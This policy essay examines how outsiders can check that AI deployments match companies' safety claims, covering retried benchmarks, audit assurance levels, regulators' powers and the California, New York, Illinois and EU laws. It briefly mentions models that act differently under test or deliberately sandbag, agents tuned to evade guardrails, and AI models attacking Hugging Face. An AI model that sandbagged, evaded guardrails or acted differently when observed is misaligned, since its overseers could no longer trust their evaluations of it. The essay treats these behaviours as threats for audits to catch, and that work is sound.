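Benchmarks make this even easier because scores vary by chance. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three server set-ups, and it got 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% of the exam questions right. They attribute the differences to randomness in how the model chooses its words. If the pass mark were 52%, a company could repeat the test until the model passed. A model with a 20% chance of passing each time would have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

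Imamura answers that verifiers should decide in advance which audits they require, rather than accept whatever the company sends. A payment provider could specify the audit tool, its version and settings, and the exact statement to prove, then reject any certificate that doesn't match. This works very well for formal proofs, because a valid proof is valid no matter how many times the company failed before finding it.

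For a benchmark, the verifier also has to fix the number of attempts, perhaps by requiring the results of the first five runs. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the TEE publishes a signed statement when it starts, before it receives the model. If the public log kept these statements, outsiders could look for audits that started but never reported a score. Keeping the questions secret would stop the company from practising on them elsewhere.

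If an audit is announced in advance, a dishonest company can design its software to pass, just as a developer can tune an agent to evade a public guardrail. This is harmless if the company has to prove the right statement, because it can pass only by enforcing the rule. If the audit relies on a code scanner or a familiar benchmark, the company may be able to pass without making the product any safer.

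The verifier also has to know what to require. A good requirement for the booking guardrail would cover foreign currencies, split charges and crashes, and few customers would think of all three. A payment provider could write the requirement once and apply it to every booking agent. Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. The best available substitute is probably a secret set of tests, which the testers would have to keep updating as attackers found new methods.

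## Who checks, with what access and under what law

A payment provider could write a good requirement for booking guardrails, but someone would still have to check that each travel company meets it. Customers and outside researchers can examine the evidence a company publishes. An independent auditor can examine confidential code and settings if the company agrees, and a regulator can demand records that the company does not want to share.

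### The public, with technical evidence

Public evidence can cover every booking because the customer's app checks an attestation report each time it connects, including after an audit ends. Customers also see their own card statements, so they could show that a $910 hotel charge went through without their approval even if the travel company's records were false. An auditor or regulator can't watch every customer's connection and is unlikely to notice one odd charge unless the customer reports it.

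However, few people can interpret this evidence. Someone booking a trip can't make sense of a measurement beginning 7d20e6b1. The app can check it, but most customers will never know whether a specialist has read the code behind it. Apple publishes its server software for anyone to inspect, but a few researchers had to run their own experiments to find that the servers seem to skip a signature check. Outsiders also can't examine what a company keeps private, such as the prompts that Meta logs only as digests.

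### Auditors with privileged access

An auditor could read the hotel tool's code, list every stored payment key, open the rules file on the live servers and ask the engineer who added the airline exemption why it is still there. The auditor could then confirm, before any customer lost money, that the agent had no second way to pay at the time of the audit. The public can't see those files, and a regulator would rarely ask for them without a complaint.

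Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote such audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI holds that AI companies should not judge their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with a large group of colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table applies them to production settings.

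| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | Comparing production settings with published claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions; some internal information | Mostly relies on the company's word |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews, the safeguards themselves | Yes, for the systems sampled, if the company is honest |
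| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and systems, with continuous monitoring | Yes, and most concealment would come to light |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Yes, even if the company tries hard to deceive |

At AAL-2, the auditor must confirm that the systems under examination are the ones the company deploys, so this is the first level at which an auditor could compare production settings with published claims. One proposed method compares the audited and deployed models statistically, but such tests often miss compressed copies. For the booking guardrail, computing digests on the payment servers would work better.

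AAL-2 also assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, so a travel company that kept one clean server for the audit might well pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January it described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if large investments began soon.

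No published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a frontier model's production safety settings with its developer's claims. Trail of Bits came closest when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service in 2025. Its consultants compared Meta's design with the source code and running machines and found the unmeasured settings file, but they were checking privacy claims, and only before launch. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI in August 2026, but they examined agents in an evaluation, not the safeguards that customers get.

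An auditor might also hesitate to criticise a company that could hire someone else next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that payment must not depend on the findings, but that this rule is not enough. Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. With so few frontier developers, that limit would be hard to meet, so the paper calls for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

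The pool of experts is also small. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to California's AI safety law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. One of the guide's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives safety reports under the law, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how hard it would be to find auditors with no ties to the companies, though they don't suggest that the contributors' advice was biased.

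### Regulators with legal powers

A regulator could obtain the emails in which the travel company's managers discussed the hotel tool, question the managers under oath, and get charge records from the payment provider. It could use this evidence to establish that the managers knew about the second payment route and kept advertising the limit anyway. Customers and auditors could find the route, but they can't force anyone to reveal who knew about it. A regulator can also seek fines or a court order to stop the practice.

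Regulators often use these powers only after harm has occurred. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and California's attorney general announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this kind. Employees can alert a regulator earlier, so the newer AI laws protect staff who report serious dangers.

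### Slot machines and diesel cars

Slot machine regulators routinely check software. In Nevada, a manufacturer must get a machine's software approved before casinos can use it. Inspectors can then visit a casino unannounced and check whether the installed program matches the approved one. GLI-11, a technical standard that many gaming regulators use, requires machines to allow an external integrity check, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on the machine's own report.

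This routine depends on a reference copy that the casino doesn't control, a trustworthy way to read the installed software, and a legal right to enter and inspect. Remote attestation could let an inspector read the software on a hosted service, but somebody else would have to approve the reference copy and grant the right to inspect. The inspectors also need supervision. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, rigged slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence.

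Comparing the installed software with an approved copy would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had run. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so its digests would have matched.

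Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted what the software did only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models for sale.

Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the same "Volkswagen problem" in AI safety evaluations. If guardrail 1.4 contained a line that switched it on only for known auditors, every server could run the approved file and still leave most customers unprotected. An auditor could find that line by reading the code, or detect its effect by making ordinary bookings from an account the company didn't recognise. A model might also behave differently under test without any such line, and nobody could find the cause by reading its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for AAL-2 auditors to investigate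 "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

### What the laws require in December 2026

The main American AI safety laws apply to developers that train very large models, so they matter mainly for the company that supplies the agent's model and would not cover the travel company. The travel company's promise about the 500-dollar limit would fall under ordinary consumer law, which forbids misleading claims about products.

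| Law | Status | Penalty for false statements | Access to the deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million | No routine inspection |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No routine inspection |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" |
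| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to the Commission | Commission can demand access to the model |

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of models. The law firm ZwillGen says developers may redact the public documents to protect trade secrets or security. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during the bill's passage, according to a California Assembly analysis.

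New York has moved close to California's model. An amendment to its RAISE Act adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The state could still add to these rules, because the law gives rulemaking powers to a new office (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

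The required disclosures would not help much with checking a running safeguard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the basic contents of New York's model report, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. None of these items is a digest, a guardrail's version number or a production setting, so a developer could comply without making a claim precise enough to check.

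The American bans on false statements are also narrow. They cover statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. All three states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's February risk report, which missed the platforms running without classifiers, might qualify if a court found the mistake reasonable.

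In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted versions of its published documents, and must report any significant failure to comply. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit requirement does not begin until January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

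The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that these audits test whether developers follow their own standards. If a framework promises "appropriate safeguards" without naming settings, the auditor will have little to compare with the live system. The law gives no explicit right to test that system, though an auditor could argue that its settings are among the materials "reasonably necessary" for the work. The penalties are also weak, since the maximum fine for a first skipped audit is about the price of an AAL-2 audit.

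In September California passed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations from January 2027 (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license auditors for large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

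The EU AI Act gives a regulator the most direct access. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Its signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model and its safeguards. The public may see only summaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that the code fully covers unintended behaviour by AI systems, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only in part.

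Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the EU AI Act to demand documents, appoint independent experts and require access to a model through its API or source code. These powers are the nearest equivalent to the slot-machine inspector's. The Act refers to access to the model, so it is less clear how far the Commission could examine the surrounding prompts, filters and settings. The Commission would normally ask for documents before requiring access. The delays it proposed in November 2025 mainly concern the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

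Singer and colleagues describe California as trusting companies to manage risks while letting government bodies verify their claims. That seems to overstate the power to verify under SB 53, which lets officials read reports and investigate suspected violations but gives them no routine way to inspect a running system. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to prescribe the design of guardrails by law, but a legislature could still require developers to identify the version they are running.

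### Secrecy, cost and constant updates

Developers worry that inspectors would leak trade secrets. The Illinois law lets developers require auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy material or take notes. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares such arrangements to those used in company mergers, where small "clean teams" examine confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. It also reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested software for keeping each side's material hidden from the other during an evaluation, though only on small systems that weren't in production. Audits inside secure hardware could similarly hide source code.

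These replies justify giving auditors access to settings that the public can't see. But *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors document their work well enough for someone else to reproduce it, and a ban on notes makes that harder. A reasonable compromise would let auditors keep digests of the files they examine.

A stronger objection is that audits create a security risk. An AAL-2 auditor can remove a model's safeguards, so each audit adds people who could misuse the model or have their credentials stolen. The contractors who gained access to Anthropic's unfiltered models show that the danger is real. Developers can reduce it by supplying monitored computers and dividing the work so that no one sees everything. An auditor who only compares production settings with published claims also needs much less access than one who tests for dangerous abilities. Most of the work of checking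 guardrail 1.4, for example, would require only permission to read the files and settings on the payment servers and to make test bookings.

A million-dollar audit would cost any developer above the 500-million-dollar revenue threshold at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. A small travel company could not afford that, but it has only one agent and a short guardrail to check. A payment provider could pay for a standard set of checks that hundreds of booking companies share. Voluntary audits put careful developers at a cost disadvantage to careless competitors that skip them, which is one of the better arguments for making audits compulsory.

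Frequent updates are harder to handle. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes annual or twice-yearly reviews of slow-changing matters such as management, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse if any changed. The booking agent's certificate could list the digests of the guardrail, the rules file and the program that calls them, so raising the limit to 5,000 dollars would cancel it immediately.

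Cancelling the certificate after every edit works well for a few files that should seldom change. But a large developer may edit prompts and filters every week, so its product would rarely be certified. Nobody has agreed on how big a change should trigger a new review, and if the company decided which edits were minor, it could let a harmful one through. The company could instead log every change before it takes effect and let the auditor choose afterwards which ones to examine.
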